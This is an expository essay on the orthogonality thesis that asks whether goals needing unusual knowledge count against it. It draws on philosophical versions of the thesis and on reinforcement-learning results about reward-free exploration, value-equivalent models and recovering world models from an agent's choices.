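# Goals that need knowledge a general world model lacks

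## What it means for competence to be independent of the goal

The orthogonality thesis, a claim in the philosophy of artificial intelligence, holds that an agent's level of ability puts hardly any limit on what its final goal can be. An agent here is anything that chooses actions to bring about some outcomes rather than others. Its final goal is what it pursues for its own sake rather than as a means. A commuter, for example, usually takes the bus only as a means of getting to work. On this view, two very capable machines could be equal in ability even if one was devoted to curing diseases and the other to something that every human being would find pointless.

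The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the thesis its name and usual wording. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) holds that "more or less any level of intelligence" could in principle go together with "more or less any final goal". By intelligence he meant roughly skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning, and he deliberately excluded moral insight. His examples were AIs whose only final goal is to count the grains of sand on the Philippine island of Boracay, to calculate decimal places of pi indefinitely, or to maximize the number of paperclips that will ever exist. The thesis matters to people who worry about AI safety because it means they can't assume that a sufficiently intelligent system would work out what is good and then do it.

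The thesis is easy to believe when the goal is making paperclips, since any decent picture of the world already contains most of what an agent needs to make them. But an agent could understand the world very well in general and still lack what it needs to please one particular stranger, settle a physics question that depends on an experiment nobody has run, or play the violin well. Whether such goals count against the thesis depends on what it claims, and its defenders have put forward more than one version.

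### Loose and strict versions

Bostrom's "more or less" allows for a few exceptions. A very unintelligent system may lack the memory to hold a complicated goal, and a mind that can rewrite itself and urgently wants to be stupid will probably not stay intelligent for long. He also noted that the thesis is about which combinations of intelligence and goals are logically possible. It does not imply that engineers could easily give a superintelligent machine the goal of their choice.

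Stuart Armstrong wrote in *General Purpose Intelligence* (2013) that the thesis "taken literally, is false". Some goals refer to the agent's own intelligence, such as the wish to be much less efficient, and an agent with that wish could hardly have become intelligent. Others are too unwieldy to have, such as one that takes five planets' worth of material to describe, or one that its owner needs twenty years to consult each time. Armstrong therefore defended a restricted thesis, that highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any final goal that is of feasible complexity and does not refer intrinsically to the agent's intelligence. A goal that is short to state but calls for unusual knowledge meets both conditions, so the restricted thesis still covers it.

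The most relevant version here comes from *Orthogonality Thesis*, an article on Arbital, a website of explanations, many of them about AI alignment. Its weak form is that "there can exist arbitrarily intelligent agents pursuing any kind of goal". This is true for a given goal if even one such agent is possible, however contorted its inner workings. In the strong form, the contortions are unnecessary, and an agent that pursues a goal faces no difficulty beyond the goal's computational tractability. A goal is tractable if a feasible amount of computation is enough to find actions that achieve it. Under the strong form, the agent need not be inefficient or have a blind spot that stops it from noticing how pointless its goal is.

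In *The Obliqueness Thesis*, Jessica Taylor gives a more exact reading of the strong form. She measures an agent's complexity by the length of the shortest program for it. Strong orthogonality then implies that this length is approximately the length needed for the intelligence, plus the length needed to specify the goal, plus a constant. Taylor thinks this is wrong because some goals reuse parts of the machinery that does the thinking and others do not, so some pairings of intelligence and goal need shorter programs than others.

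### One world model, one planner and a free slot

All these versions are based on a picture of a machine with three parts. A world model predicts what will happen, including how the world will respond to the agent's actions. A planner proposes courses of action and uses the world model to predict where each one leads. An objective, usually a reward function or utility function, assigns a number to each predicted outcome. The planner looks for the policy π (a rule for what to do in each situation) with the highest expected value of the objective U, using the world model to calculate that expectation.

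Nothing in the world model or the planner refers to the content of U, so an engineer could replace "number of paperclips" with "number of patients cured" and leave the rest of the machine alone. An earlier draft of Armstrong's paper, *General purpose intelligence*, describes the utility function as "packaged neatly and separately from the intelligence module", so that demonstrating the thesis amounts to replacing one utility function with another. Armstrong also based an argument on what he called an Oracle, a superintelligent system that accurately answers questions about the consequences of decisions. If the Oracle is connected to a human-level AI with goal G, the AI can ask what would follow from each available action and pick the one that best achieves G. The combination is a superintelligent agent with goal G, so anyone who denies that such an agent is possible must also deny that anyone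 could build the Oracle.

Beren Millidge pointed out in *Orthogonality is expensive* (2023) that many actual learning systems train directly on one reward and never separate the three parts, because planning from scratch at every step takes so much computation. Millidge also drew a distinction that the literature tends to blur, between orthogonality in design, the claim that people could build an advanced AI for any goal, and orthogonality at runtime, the ability of a single AI to switch between arbitrary goals while it operates. Designers who know the goal in advance can fit the whole system to it, including what the system learns, but a system that switches goals at runtime has to use the world model it already has.

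An agent's goal can therefore be changed freely only in a limited sense. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents need world models*, proved that an agent can't be competent at a wide range of goals that take several steps unless it has learned a model that predicts how its surroundings respond to what it does. This supports at least the first part of the three-part picture. But they also showed that an agent needs a more accurate model to achieve more complex goals. An agent may therefore be given a new goal when its model is too poor to predict which actions would achieve it.

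### The paid-agent comparison

The main argument for strong orthogonality compares two agents that want different things and do the same work. In Arbital's version, aliens come to Earth and credibly offer a million dollars' worth of new wealth for every paperclip people make. People would have no intellectual difficulty with this. They would have to estimate how many paperclips a given policy would produce and search for a policy that produces many. They would think about wire, factories and shipping. They would also keep harvesting and eating food, however much the aliens paid, because they would need it to keep making paperclips.

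Suppose that another agent, just as able, wants paperclips for their own sake. It faces the same two problems, because the owner's reason for running a factory makes no difference to how many paperclips it produces. So if the paid agent can work out what to do, the agent that wants paperclips can too, and it can act on the answer without waiting for payment. Arbital restates strong orthogonality as the claim that, to whatever extent someone could bring about an outcome for a huge reward, the corresponding agent that wants the outcome can be at least as good at bringing it about.

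*Orthogonality* is a later restatement that uses microscopic titanium cubes instead of paperclips. It appears in If Anyone Builds It, the online supplement to a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. For any mind that could calculate how to produce the cubes in exchange for payment, there is another possible mind with those calculations "hooked right into the action system". The supplement's claim that pursuing a goal for its own sake is "almost never that much" harder is a little more cautious than Arbital's.

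Armstrong had already sketched how to build the second agent out of the first. The sketch combines an employer and an employee in a single program. The employer part checks how well the work is going and issues an internal reward, and the employee part does the planning and pursues only that reward. From outside, the whole program pursues the employer's goal. The employer part can be simple, but it must be able to detect whether its goal is being met, so Armstrong limited the construction to goals that the employer can measure. A counting device is enough if the goal is to make paperclips. If nobody knows how to recognize that a goal has been met, the construction fails because nobody can build the employer part.

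This comparison varies the motive and holds ability fixed, including everything the two agents know. If neither agent knows how to make a paperclip, they are equally stuck, and the result is the same. The comparison supports the claim that two such agents would be equally good at the same goal, but it gives no reason to think that a single agent would be equally good at two different goals.

### Does the tractability exception make the claim empty?

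Strong orthogonality makes an exception for difficulty that comes from the goal itself. Arbital's two examples are making the number of apples on a table both even and odd, which is self-contradictory, and controlling a cryptographic hash of the state of the universe, which nobody could do. Excluding impossible goals is reasonable, but if defenders can call any hard goal intractable, no goal could count as a counterexample.

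Critics noticed this early. Anton Geraschenko (2016), commenting on the Arbital article, suspected that the thesis is "true-but-useless" when its supporters defend it and "useful-but-implausible" when they apply it. The AI researcher Nora Belrose later called it trivial, false or meaningless, depending on how one reads it. The essay *contra nora belrose on orthogonality thesis being trivial* replied that Yudkowsky once argued for building a superintelligent AI as fast as possible, because he thought it would discover the meaning of life and achieve it, and that he gave up this argument after thinking about orthogonality. This is a fair defense of the weak form, since a claim that changes an informed person's mind about what to build was not trivial to that person. It doesn't defend the strong form, which is the one that contains the exemption.

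Defenders have used the exemption generously. *beliefs are chosen to serve goals* argues that a worm with 302 neurons cannot want a job, because nothing in the worm's model of the world corresponds to jobs; a commenter replied that conceptual complexity should count as part of tractability. Taylor discussed mathematical statements that no proof can settle, and a commenter there asked whether a goal that depends on such a statement is therefore intractable too. Each reply is defensible on its own, but if defenders keep using the exemption this way, strong orthogonality is reduced to the tautology that hard-to-pursue goals are hard to pursue.

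Arbital guards against this by limiting the tractability exemption to the search for external actions that achieve external goals. If agents found it especially hard to go on wanting paperclips as they became more intelligent, or to design successors that also want paperclips, that would contradict the thesis, and defenders could not attribute it to the difficulty of making paperclips. The article states that orthogonality should be true as a matter of fact, not because of how someone defined the problem.

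With the safeguard in place, the strong form makes a substantive claim, which some people dispute. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, an essay of April 2026, accepts that a brilliant paperclip maximizer is logically possible. It argues that such an agent would have to keep doing extra work to keep its idea of a paperclip coherent as its understanding of physics changed, and that it could lose to rivals without that burden. In the comments on the Arbital article, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano raised the related possibility that a system's medium-level behavior has to reflect its goals in some detail, so that a more complicated goal takes at least slightly more work to pursue. If either of them is right, strong orthogonality is false or needs weakening, even with the exemption.

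The safeguard has one large exemption, which covers difficulty with the outward search. Running an experiment, surveying a beach and interviewing a stranger are all external actions, so the exemption applies to an agent that must do these things before it can make progress. Strong orthogonality can therefore be true however many goals require rare knowledge that is hard to obtain, but it doesn't specify how hard those goals are to achieve.

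### Knowledge that only one goal requires

People often pair the thesis with a separate claim, that an agent with a good general world model and a good planner could pursue almost any goal equally well. A general world model is one that an agent has learned without any particular final goal. Such a model would include the metallurgy, economics and logistics used in making paperclips, because they help with many other things too. Goal-specific knowledge is knowledge that one goal requires and most other goals give no reason to acquire. The goal-specific learning cost is the extra data, time, computation or experiments that an agent with the general model needs to acquire this knowledge.

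Some critics doubt that anything learns without a goal. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that evolved intelligence is "inherently value-laden" because what an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish. This is hard to dispute for organisms. It does not show that a machine trained on a broad sample of the world must be just as selective, but it is a good reason to treat the general world model as an idealization that real systems approach to different degrees.

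An agent can fall short of a goal in at least five ways, which call for different remedies.

*The variable is not represented.* The worm has trouble with jobs because its model cannot represent facts about them. Artificial systems can have milder forms of the same problem. Zhu, Penachio and colleagues (2026) described learned world models whose internal states fail to represent key physical properties of the scene, which causes planning to fail.

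*The variable is represented but its value is unknown.* An agent that wants to report the number of sand grains on Boracay may know what a grain is and what counting is, but it doesn't know the number and can't work it out by reasoning alone.

*The facts suffice but the computation is too hard.* The definition of pi determines all its digits, so an agent that wants an extremely remote digit needs no more information about the world. But it may never have enough computation to find that digit.

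*The goal's terms have no settled meaning in the model.* Geraschenko asked about an agent that wants to maximize phlogiston, the substance early chemists thought things released when they burned. Modern chemistry has no such substance. An agent that learns modern chemistry must either drop the goal or decide what would count as fulfilling it, which it cannot work out from chemistry alone.

*The agent knows what to do but lacks the skill.* Someone can read manuals on glassblowing, describe each step correctly and still crack their first vases.

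A single goal can involve several of these problems at once. Someone who wants to make a stranger happy may not know what the stranger likes, may be unsure what happiness is, and may still be clumsy in conversation after learning both. Distinguishing the five still helps, because a remedy for one can be useless against another. For example, more observation can help someone count grains of sand but not find phlogiston, which doesn't exist.

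### What would count as a counterexample

Strong orthogonality and the claim about general world models need different tests. A counterexample to strong orthogonality would be a goal that an agent pursues well for pay, but that an equally knowledgeable and skilled agent pursues worse because it wants the outcome for its own sake. A self-contradictory goal does not qualify. Armstrong held that an intelligent agent can have such a goal. In his example, the agent sets out to disprove modus ponens, the rule that "if A then B" and "A" together imply "B", and soon realizes that it has to prove classical logic inconsistent. Failing to do so is not a defect in the agent. A goal that is just as hard for a paid agent does not qualify either. This rules out most examples of missing knowledge, such as the number of grains in a pile of sand, because being paid does not give the agent the knowledge it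 lacks.

Goals with unsettled meanings are a partial exception. A paid agent that no longer knows what counts as a paperclip can ask the aliens, who will pay for some objects and not others, but an agent that wants paperclips for their own sake has nobody to ask. The comparison implicitly gives only the paid agent a judge, and much of that agent's competence may depend on the judge when the terms of the goal are in doubt.

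Testing the claim about general world models means holding the agent fixed and changing the goal. A counterexample is a consistent goal that some agent could pursue competently, but that an agent with a good general world model and a good planner pursues poorly until it has learned a substantial amount specific to that goal. The amount must be substantial because every goal requires a few local facts, such as who sells wire to a paperclip maker. Even the older dispute about motives has no agreed threshold. Yudkowsky was willing to call orthogonality true if a paperclip maximizer could be, say, 95 percent as cognitively efficient as any other agent with equivalent resources. Christiano had taken the thesis to require that the gap shrink toward zero as systems become more sophisticated.

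The extra effort a goal requires also depends on how much of the necessary learning an agent would do anyway. A convergent subgoal is one that helps with very many different final goals, such as acquiring money or computing power, or preserving oneself. Bostrom argued that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue such subgoals whatever they ultimately want, although *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) reports that nobody yet has a satisfactory general formalization of the claim about power. Much knowledge is convergent in the same sense. Arbital considers the objection that a paperclip maximizer without curiosity would neglect electromagnetism, and replies that a competent one would study it as soon as it saw that electromagnetism helps to make paperclips. This reply works for physics but less well for the number of grains of sand on Boracay, which hardly any other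 goal would lead an agent to count. Arbital also concedes that an agent must choose which experiments to run, and that this choice needs some ordering of what is worth knowing. It appeals to convergent subgoals here without stating the premise it needs.

An agent that lacks some knowledge now may still be able to acquire it. It may not know how many grains of sand lie on Boracay, for example, but be able to find out. When a goal needs knowledge the agent lacks, defenders of orthogonality usually concede the gap but reply that the agent can learn what it needs once it has the goal. This reply is strong where a survey or a few months of practice would close the gap. It is weaker where the only informative experiment takes decades, or where the computation would outlast the agent. It has no force against the phlogiston maximizer, because there is nothing further about phlogiston to find out.

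## What it costs to learn a model that serves every goal

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by acting and observing what follows. At least in simplified worlds, its theorists can measure the sample complexity of learning a general world model, which is the number of trials a learner needs to reach a stated accuracy. To find out how many extra trials generality requires, they compare an agent that knows its goal from the start with one that must explore before it is told its goal. If the second agent explores thoroughly enough, it needs no more trials when given a new goal, because it can plan from the records it already has.

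### Exploring before the goal arrives

Jin, Simchowitz and colleagues made this comparison exact in *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (2020). Their agent has S states and can take one of A actions in each. Each action leads to a random next state, with probabilities the agent doesn't know at the outset. An episode lasts H steps, after which the agent starts again. A reward function gives every step a number between 0 and 1, so an episode can earn at most H. A policy is good enough if its expected total is within ε of the best possible.

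In the exploration phase, the agent acts for a number of episodes without reward and records what happens. In the planning phase, it loses access to the world, receives a reward function and must produce a good policy from its records alone. Whoever chooses the reward function may pick the one that makes this hardest.

Jin and colleagues' algorithm has four steps:

1. For each state and each step of the episode, the agent invents a temporary reward for being in that state at that step. It uses an existing learning algorithm to find policies that get there as often as possible.
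2. It picks policies at random from this collection, runs them and records every transition.
3. It counts how often each action in each state led to each next state, which gives it an estimated table of chances.
4. When a real reward function arrives, it plans with the estimated table as if the table were correct.

An agent given one reward function in advance needs about S·A·H²/ε² episodes, ignoring constants and logarithms. Preparing for every reward function takes at least about S²·A·H²/ε² episodes, which is S times as many. Suppose a world has 1,000 states, 10 actions and 10 steps per episode, and ε is 0.1, or 1 percent of the maximum reward per episode. Learning to serve one goal then takes about 10⁸ episodes, or a little over three years at one episode per second. Learning to serve every goal takes at least about 10¹¹ episodes, or more than three thousand years at the same rate.

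The guarantee for their own algorithm is looser than this minimum. It grows with H⁵ instead of H² and has an extra term that dominates unless ε is very small. Later algorithms have tighter guarantees. *Reward-Free Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (Zhang, Zhou and Gu, 2021) lists one that matches the minimum, up to logarithmic factors, in worlds where the transition probabilities stay the same from step to step. Jin and colleagues proved that no algorithm can remove the extra factor of S.

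Even with this much exploration, the algorithm ignores any state that no policy can reach with more than a tiny probability, about one in two million in the example. This is harmless for most goals, because such a state can hardly affect the total reward. But if an agent's only goal is to reach one of those states, even its best policy would get almost no reward on average. A policy that never tries to reach the state is then also within ε of the best, so the guarantee holds but doesn't help the agent.

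### Where the extra factor comes from

Suppose an action drops a ball into one of 1,000 bins, each with a chance close to one in a thousand. If an agent earns a reward whenever the ball lands in a set of 500 bins chosen in advance, it only needs to estimate the chance of hitting that set. About 2,500 drops are enough to do this with a typical error of one percentage point. Now suppose somebody names the set after looking at the agent's records. That person can choose the bins whose chances the agent has overestimated, so that the small errors add up instead of canceling out. Keeping the error to one percentage point for the worst possible set takes roughly 1.6 million drops.

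Jin and colleagues built their proof on a similar case. From each of many states, an action leads with almost equal probability to any of a large number of end states, and the agent must be ready for exponentially many ways of rewarding those end states. It can succeed only by learning nearly all of these probabilities for every state it might act from. The two factors of S therefore come from the number of states the agent acts from and the number it might arrive in. An agent with one known reward needs only the average value of where each action leads.

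The proof left open what happens when the agent has to serve a smaller number of goals that somebody fixed in advance.

### A million goals for little more than the price of one

Zhang, Ma and Singla (2020), in *Task-agnostic Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, answered much of that question. Their agent also explores without a reward, and afterwards has to find good policies for N different tasks. During exploration it needs to know how many tasks there will be, but not what they are. The exploration algorithm doesn't depend on a goal. It starts by rating every action in every state as highly promising, then lowers each rating as the agent gathers experience of that action. The agent always heads for the most promising experience it can still reach.

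The number of episodes the algorithm needs grows with log N, where N is the number of tasks. Learning the tasks one after another would multiply the number of episodes by N, because data gathered for one task may include little about the parts of the world that matter for another. For a million tasks, the natural logarithm is about 14. In the example world, that turns 10⁸ episodes into about 10⁹, still far short of 10¹¹. The logarithm reaches 1,000, the size of the extra factor, only when N is around 10⁴³⁴. These figures again ignore constants, and the algorithm's own guarantee has extra powers of H.

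*Minimax-Optimal Reward-Agnostic Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) sharpened the result. If the number of fixed reward functions is at most polynomial in S, A and H, exploring for all of them takes the same number of episodes as learning one, up to logarithmic factors. Extending the guarantee to every possible reward function takes S times as many episodes.

So the large data requirement applies to worst-case goals. A stranger with peculiar tastes didn't choose them by studying the agent's errors, and a peculiar goal fixed independently of the agent's data takes no more data here than an ordinary one. But a philosopher looking for a counterexample can look at what an agent has learned and then pick a goal that depends on exactly what it got wrong. Any agent with limited data is likely to fail some goal chosen this way. That contradicts the claim that a general model serves every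 goal equally well, but it is weak evidence about the goals that anyone is likely to have.

In Zhang, Ma and Singla's setting, the agent never sees the reward functions themselves, only samples of reward attached to what it recorded. They proved that the log N factor is then unavoidable, using a world whose workings the agent already knows completely, so that it needs data only to learn what the N tasks reward. When the number of tasks is very large, learning the rewards can therefore take more data than learning how the world works.

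The theorems also take the number of states, S, as given, but a goal may depend on a detail that those states don't distinguish. Adding one yes-or-no detail doubles the number of states, and adding twenty multiplies it by about a million. The learning needed for even a single goal is proportional to S, so it can rise steeply if the agent has to track everything that some goal might mention. The choice of states can matter much more than the choice of reward function.

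It is also unclear how well the number of goals measures the difficulty of learning. A million goals about the temperature of one room are surely easier to serve than a million unrelated ones. *Optimal Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists as an open problem whether algorithms can exploit structure that reward functions share, so that the resources needed for learning depend on the complexity of the set of goals rather than only on its size.

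### When states resemble one another

All of these figures come from tabular worlds, in which an agent can't use what it learns about one state to predict anything about another. In real environments it can generalize, just as someone who has learned how one door opens knows a good deal about other doors.

In *On Reward-Free Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2020) studied a world in which d numbers, called features, describe each combination of state and action. They assumed that the rewards and the chances of moving to each next state are linear functions of these features. An agent can then learn enough to serve every goal of this type by exploring without a goal for about d³·H⁶/ε² episodes. This number doesn't depend on the number of states, which can even be infinite.

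The result doesn't cover a goal that depends on something the features leave out. Zhang, Zhou and Gu removed this restriction on goals by assuming instead that the world's transition probabilities are a weighted mixture of d known components, so the agent has to learn only the weights. After about H⁴·d·(H+d)/ε² episodes, it can serve arbitrary reward functions. With 20 components, and with H and ε as before, that is about 6 × 10⁸ episodes however many states there are, compared with a minimum of 10¹¹ for the tabular world with 1,000 states.

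The agent has less to learn because it is given the components before it starts. A general world model learned from a great deal of varied experience might supply them for a new environment, which would be a good reason to expect unusual goals to require little further learning. But the theorem assumes that the components are correct and does not show how to find them.

But Wang and colleagues also proved that an agent exploring without a goal can need exponentially many episodes if its features are good enough only to express the value of acting optimally, and don't describe how the world moves from state to state. Under the same assumption, an agent that knows its goal in advance needs only polynomially many episodes in deterministic worlds, where every action has a certain outcome. This gap is far larger than a factor of S, but it shrinks if the agent can use a simulator to see what follows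 from any state and action without having to get there first. In deterministic worlds, a polynomial number of queries is then enough. Part of the difficulty of learning a general model is therefore reaching the situations worth observing.

### What a model can leave out

An agent that knows its goal can save memory as well as data by modeling only what matters to that goal. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, worked out exactly when this is safe.

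Many planning methods repeat one calculation. They start with a function that assigns each state a number, as a guess at its value. They then compute an improved guess for a given policy by adding the immediate reward to the average value of the next state, discounted so that later rewards count for less. The model of the world is used only to compute that average. Grimm and colleagues call two models value equivalent, for a chosen set of policies and a chosen set of functions, if both models always give the same result in this calculation. An agent that will only ever use those policies and functions loses nothing by using the simpler model.

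Adding policies or functions can only rule models out. In the example world, a full model contains about ten million transition probabilities, one for each combination of state, action and next state. Grimm and colleagues proved an upper bound on how many of these probabilities remain free. If the policies together cover all ten actions, each additional function that is not a weighted sum of the earlier ones lowers this bound by 10,000. After 1,000 such functions the bound reaches zero, and only the true model qualifies. An agent whose memory is too small to hold the true model then cannot represent any model that qualifies.

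This doesn't fit neatly with the exploration results. An exact model is needed for as few as a thousand functions, whereas much more exploration is needed only when there are exponentially many rewards. The results differ because the exploration results allow an error of up to ε, and an agent with that tolerance can serve many goals with a model that is slightly wrong nearly everywhere.

In the later paper *Proper Value Equivalence*, Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2021) asked how much a model can leave out if it has to give the correct value of every policy for one fixed reward. Usually more than one model qualifies, and planning with any of them produces an optimal policy for that reward. They also argued that MuZero, a game-playing system that plans with a learned model, can be understood as approximately minimizing the error in these values. A model that qualifies can be completely wrong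 about features irrelevant to the fixed reward, such as the background of an image. But a new reward may depend on the background, and an agent whose model has it wrong will then plan confidently and badly, even though the model was sufficient for the old reward.

### What competence at many goals proves

One can also start from an agent's competence and ask what it must have learned, as Richens and colleagues did to prove that general agents must have world models. Their proof shows how an observer can recover the model from the agent's choices, and how accurate the model has to be.

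Their goals are sequences of sub-goals, such as the steps of a repair that a maintenance robot must carry out in order. The number of sub-goals is the goal's depth, and n is the greatest depth the agent can handle. The agent has a failure rate δ if its chance of achieving each goal up to that depth is at least (1−δ) times the best achievable chance. The theorem is about P, the true probability that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state. From the agent's choices alone, an observer can calculate an estimate of P with an error of at most

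√(2P(1−P)/((n−1)(1−δ))).

The method resembles offering a robot a series of bets. Suppose a lever sometimes jams. An observer gives the robot the goal of pulling the lever 50 times and having it jam either at most k times or more than k times. The robot's first action commits it to one of these two outcomes. The observer repeats this with larger values of k until the robot changes its choice. A competent robot switches when k is close to the number of jams it should expect, so the observer can estimate the chance of a jam from the switching point.

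The bound shrinks as n grows, even for an agent that often fails. This is good evidence that general competence requires general knowledge. The proof needs only a small collection of simple goals, so training on a limited range of tasks might produce a model that is useful for many others. But Richens and colleagues showed that an agent that cares only about the immediate result of its next action can behave optimally while its choices reveal nothing about the probabilities.

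The formula also shows what an agent doesn't have to learn. An agent with n = 51 and δ = 0.04 can handle sequences of 51 sub-goals with at least 96 percent of the best achievable success rate. For an outcome with P = 0.5, the error is at most about 0.10, so the observer learns that the true chance is somewhere near one half. For an outcome with P = 0.001, the error is at most about 0.006, which is smaller but six times P itself. Estimates of zero and 0.007 would both satisfy that bound. The agent would have to handle goals about 2,080 sub-goals deep for the bound to fall to the size of P.

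An agent competent at very many goals may therefore know nothing useful about rare events. It may know more than we can infer from its competence, but the theorem gives no reason to expect that. This matters if the goal is, for example, to prevent a type of accident that happens once in a thousand operations. An agent could do nearly everything else well and still be unable to tell whether its precautions make the accident ten times more likely or ten times less likely.

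The experiment in the same paper does not settle this. Richens and colleagues generated a single random environment with 20 states and 5 actions, in which each action in a given state had at most five possible outcomes. They gave agents between 500 and 10,000 steps of random experience and then tried to recover a model from the agents' choices. For goals of depth 50, the average error fell from 0.157 with the least experience to 0.034 with the most. The recovery worked even though every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption. But these agents planned with an explicit learned model, so they certainly contained a model to recover. With so few outcomes, the average probability of a possible outcome was at least one in five, so a low average error over all outcomes is weak evidence of accuracy on rare ones.

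The theorem assumed that the agent always sees the full state of the world. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removed this assumption and also allowed agents that choose at random. The new bound requires a failure rate below one half and is looser, mainly because it includes an additional 1/n. With n = 50 and δ = 0.04, the error for an outcome with P = 0.001 can reach 0.035, or 35 times P, although the agent now has to handle goals 101 sub-goals deep.

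The agent must know the workings of a world it can't see because its goals refer to hidden states. It gets credit for bringing about the right hidden events even if it never finds out that it did, and it needs to know the underlying probabilities to decide which events to bet on. Cifuentes points out that if the goals referred only to what the agent observes, it could act optimally without knowing the underlying world. An agent trained only on goals with visible results might therefore never learn the hidden variable that a later goal requires.

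Cifuentes also found that a much smaller set of goals is enough to recover a model. In these goals, the agent only has to choose between two sequences. The error shrinks faster as n grows, roughly as (log n)/n. This procedure also misses rare events, recording any probability below about 0.056 as zero when the agent is perfectly optimal and n = 50.

### Is generality too expensive to be the default?

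Beren Millidge argued in *Orthogonality is expensive* that people should not expect advanced systems to have a separate world model, planner and goal that someone could swap freely. To be ready for arbitrary goals, a system has to learn and store information that its current goal doesn't need, and give up the shortcuts that come from doing one kind of task repeatedly. Millidge saw this as a trade-off between specificity and generality, with full flexibility at one extreme and most systems ending up somewhere in between, depending on which resources are scarce.

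The results above show that the data needed to learn a general model depends on how general it must be, a distinction the essay doesn't make. Exploring for a million fixed goals takes little more data than exploring for one, so the essay is too pessimistic about the data needed for any list of goals that people could write down. Millidge appealed to the no-free-lunch theorem, which roughly states that no learning method beats any other on average over all possible problems. But the exploration results hold the world fixed and vary only the goal, and an agent that has learned how one world works can reuse that knowledge for every goal in it. The essay's argument is right about full generality in the strict sense, which takes a factor of S more data in a tabular world and can take exponentially more in harder ones.

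A commenter on the essay drew a similar distinction for foundation models, large models that developers train on very broad data and then adapt to particular uses. The commenter suggested that these models are good at pursuing any goal that is plausible given their training data, including most goals people have. If so, they resemble an agent that explored for a long list of goals and has no guarantee for goals outside it.

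The argument is much stronger for memory and computation, which sample complexity does not measure. In the example world, a policy for one goal is a list of 10,000 entries, one action for each state at each step. The table of transition probabilities has ten million entries, a thousand times as many. An agent with the policy just looks up its next action, whereas an agent with only the table has to go through all ten million entries about ten times to plan for a new goal. Storing the table and planning with it are both easy in a world this small. In a world as detailed as the real one, an agent could do neither exactly and would have to decide what to simplify, which is hard to do well without some idea of what the goals will be.

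The effort of learning a general model gives designers a reason to build specialized systems, but it doesn't show that general ones must perform badly. It also makes what a system keeps very important. The agent in reward-free exploration stores its records, so it only has to plan again when its goal changes. *Orthogonality is expensive*, by contrast, describes a system trained only on a single reward, which never learns what is irrelevant to that reward. If a new goal depends on the missing information, more planning will not help, and the system has to gather more data from the world.

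## How learned models come to leave out variables a goal needs

A trained model can lack a variable even when its training data contained it. Training adjusts a model to reduce some measure of error, so the model tends to keep the information that reduces that error most. It may never learn a variable that hardly affects the error, even if a later goal depends entirely on that variable. Collecting more data of the same kind may not help, because the variable was already in the data.

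*What a World Model Represents Is Three Questions* (Vakalis, 2026) divides the problem into reachability, admission and assignment. A variable is reachable if some training signal contains enough information to identify it. It is admitted if it enters the model's internal state in a form that a simple readout can recover. Assignment is which source of information the model relies on when more than one would work.

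Variables differ in how a model can learn them. An object's color is visible in every frame, so a model that learns to reconstruct its images will probably pick it up. A model needs memory to retain an instruction that flashes up once. Friction is a latent variable, so a model has to infer it from how things move over time. Other variables never appear in the observations, and a model can learn them only through something else it has to predict, such as a reward.

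### What a single reward teaches

To find out what different targets teach a model, Vakalis built an artificial environment with four slowly changing quantities. A fixed transformation turned them into small images, which also contained a large, irrelevant pattern that varied much more. A linear readout could still recover the four quantities from the images with an R² of about 0.85. R² is the share of a variable's variation that a readout recovers, so 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average.

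The model was a version of DreamerV3, which learns a world model and uses it to train its behavior. It was trained to reconstruct the images and predict a target. When the target was a single reward, a fixed weighted sum of the four quantities, a readout from the model's internal state recovered the four quantities with an R² of 0.10. When the target was all four quantities, R² was 0.765. The model's size, the training budget and the readout were the same in both cases.

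The two targets also differed in format, so Vakalis ran another test that changed only the number of independent targets. The model learned one quantity from one target, two from two, and so on up to four. Giving a single target more weight in training did not make the model learn a second quantity. When Vakalis shuffled the targets so that they no longer matched the images, the effect disappeared.

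A single reward gives the model information about one combination of the quantities, much as the total on a restaurant bill reveals little about the price of each dish. If a later goal combines the same quantities differently, value equivalence for the first reward is not enough, because the model needs to represent each quantity separately.

The number of targets matters only for variables that the model doesn't learn in other ways. In another environment, where all four quantities were clearly visible in each frame, the model learned all of them without any reward. Training it on a single reward was then enough for control, giving at least 90 percent of the return achieved with the full set of targets. The model is therefore most likely to leave out variables that are faint or obscured by something more conspicuous.

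### A variable worth a third of a percent

Vakalis's most relevant experiment for general world models used no reward. Each episode had its own hidden coefficient, which set how strongly each reading depended on the previous one. No single frame revealed the coefficient, but a simple regression on the products of successive readings estimated it with an R² of 0.81.

Vakalis trained five models to predict the next token, a small piece of the observation sequence. None of them learned the coefficient. Readouts from every part of the internal state that Vakalis tested did no better than chance at any point in the episode.

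The models probably left out the coefficient because it would barely have improved their predictions. Vakalis calculated that using it perfectly would have reduced the total prediction loss by only 0.32 to 0.35 percent. When Vakalis kept the architecture, data and number of training steps the same but added an output that had to predict the coefficient, a readout recovered it with an R² of 0.78. In a second run, the model memorized the training episodes and failed on new ones until Vakalis gave the new target ten times as much weight. The extra weight raised R² to 0.73 and made that model's ordinary predictions less than 1 percent worse.

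So a model that learns only by prediction serves some goals better than others. It tends to leave out variables that barely improve prediction, even when they matter enormously to someone. These models would have been useless to an engineer whose goal was to keep that coefficient steady, although they predicted nearly everything else about as well as they could have with it included.

It is unclear how far this extends to larger systems. Vakalis used three kinds of compact model in artificial environments and makes no claim about natural images. The coefficient result comes from one environment, and Vakalis calls it exploratory because the analysis followed a planned test that had failed. In a different environment, a model trained without rewards did learn a parameter that showed only over time. A readout can also miss information that a model stores in a complicated form. And a larger model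 trained for longer may well achieve a reduction in loss of a third of a percent, since training favors any reduction, however small.

### A model can rely on the wrong clue

A model can sometimes learn the same variable from the data in two ways. In one experiment, a parameter was visible in each frame, and a model could also infer it from how the system responded to known actions. The model relied on the visible clue in both settings tested, including one where losing the other source would have increased the training loss more. This contradicted Vakalis's advance prediction that the model would rely on whichever source would increase the loss more if it were missing. When Vakalis removed the visible clue during training, the same kind of model learned the parameter from the responses, with an R² of 0.90.

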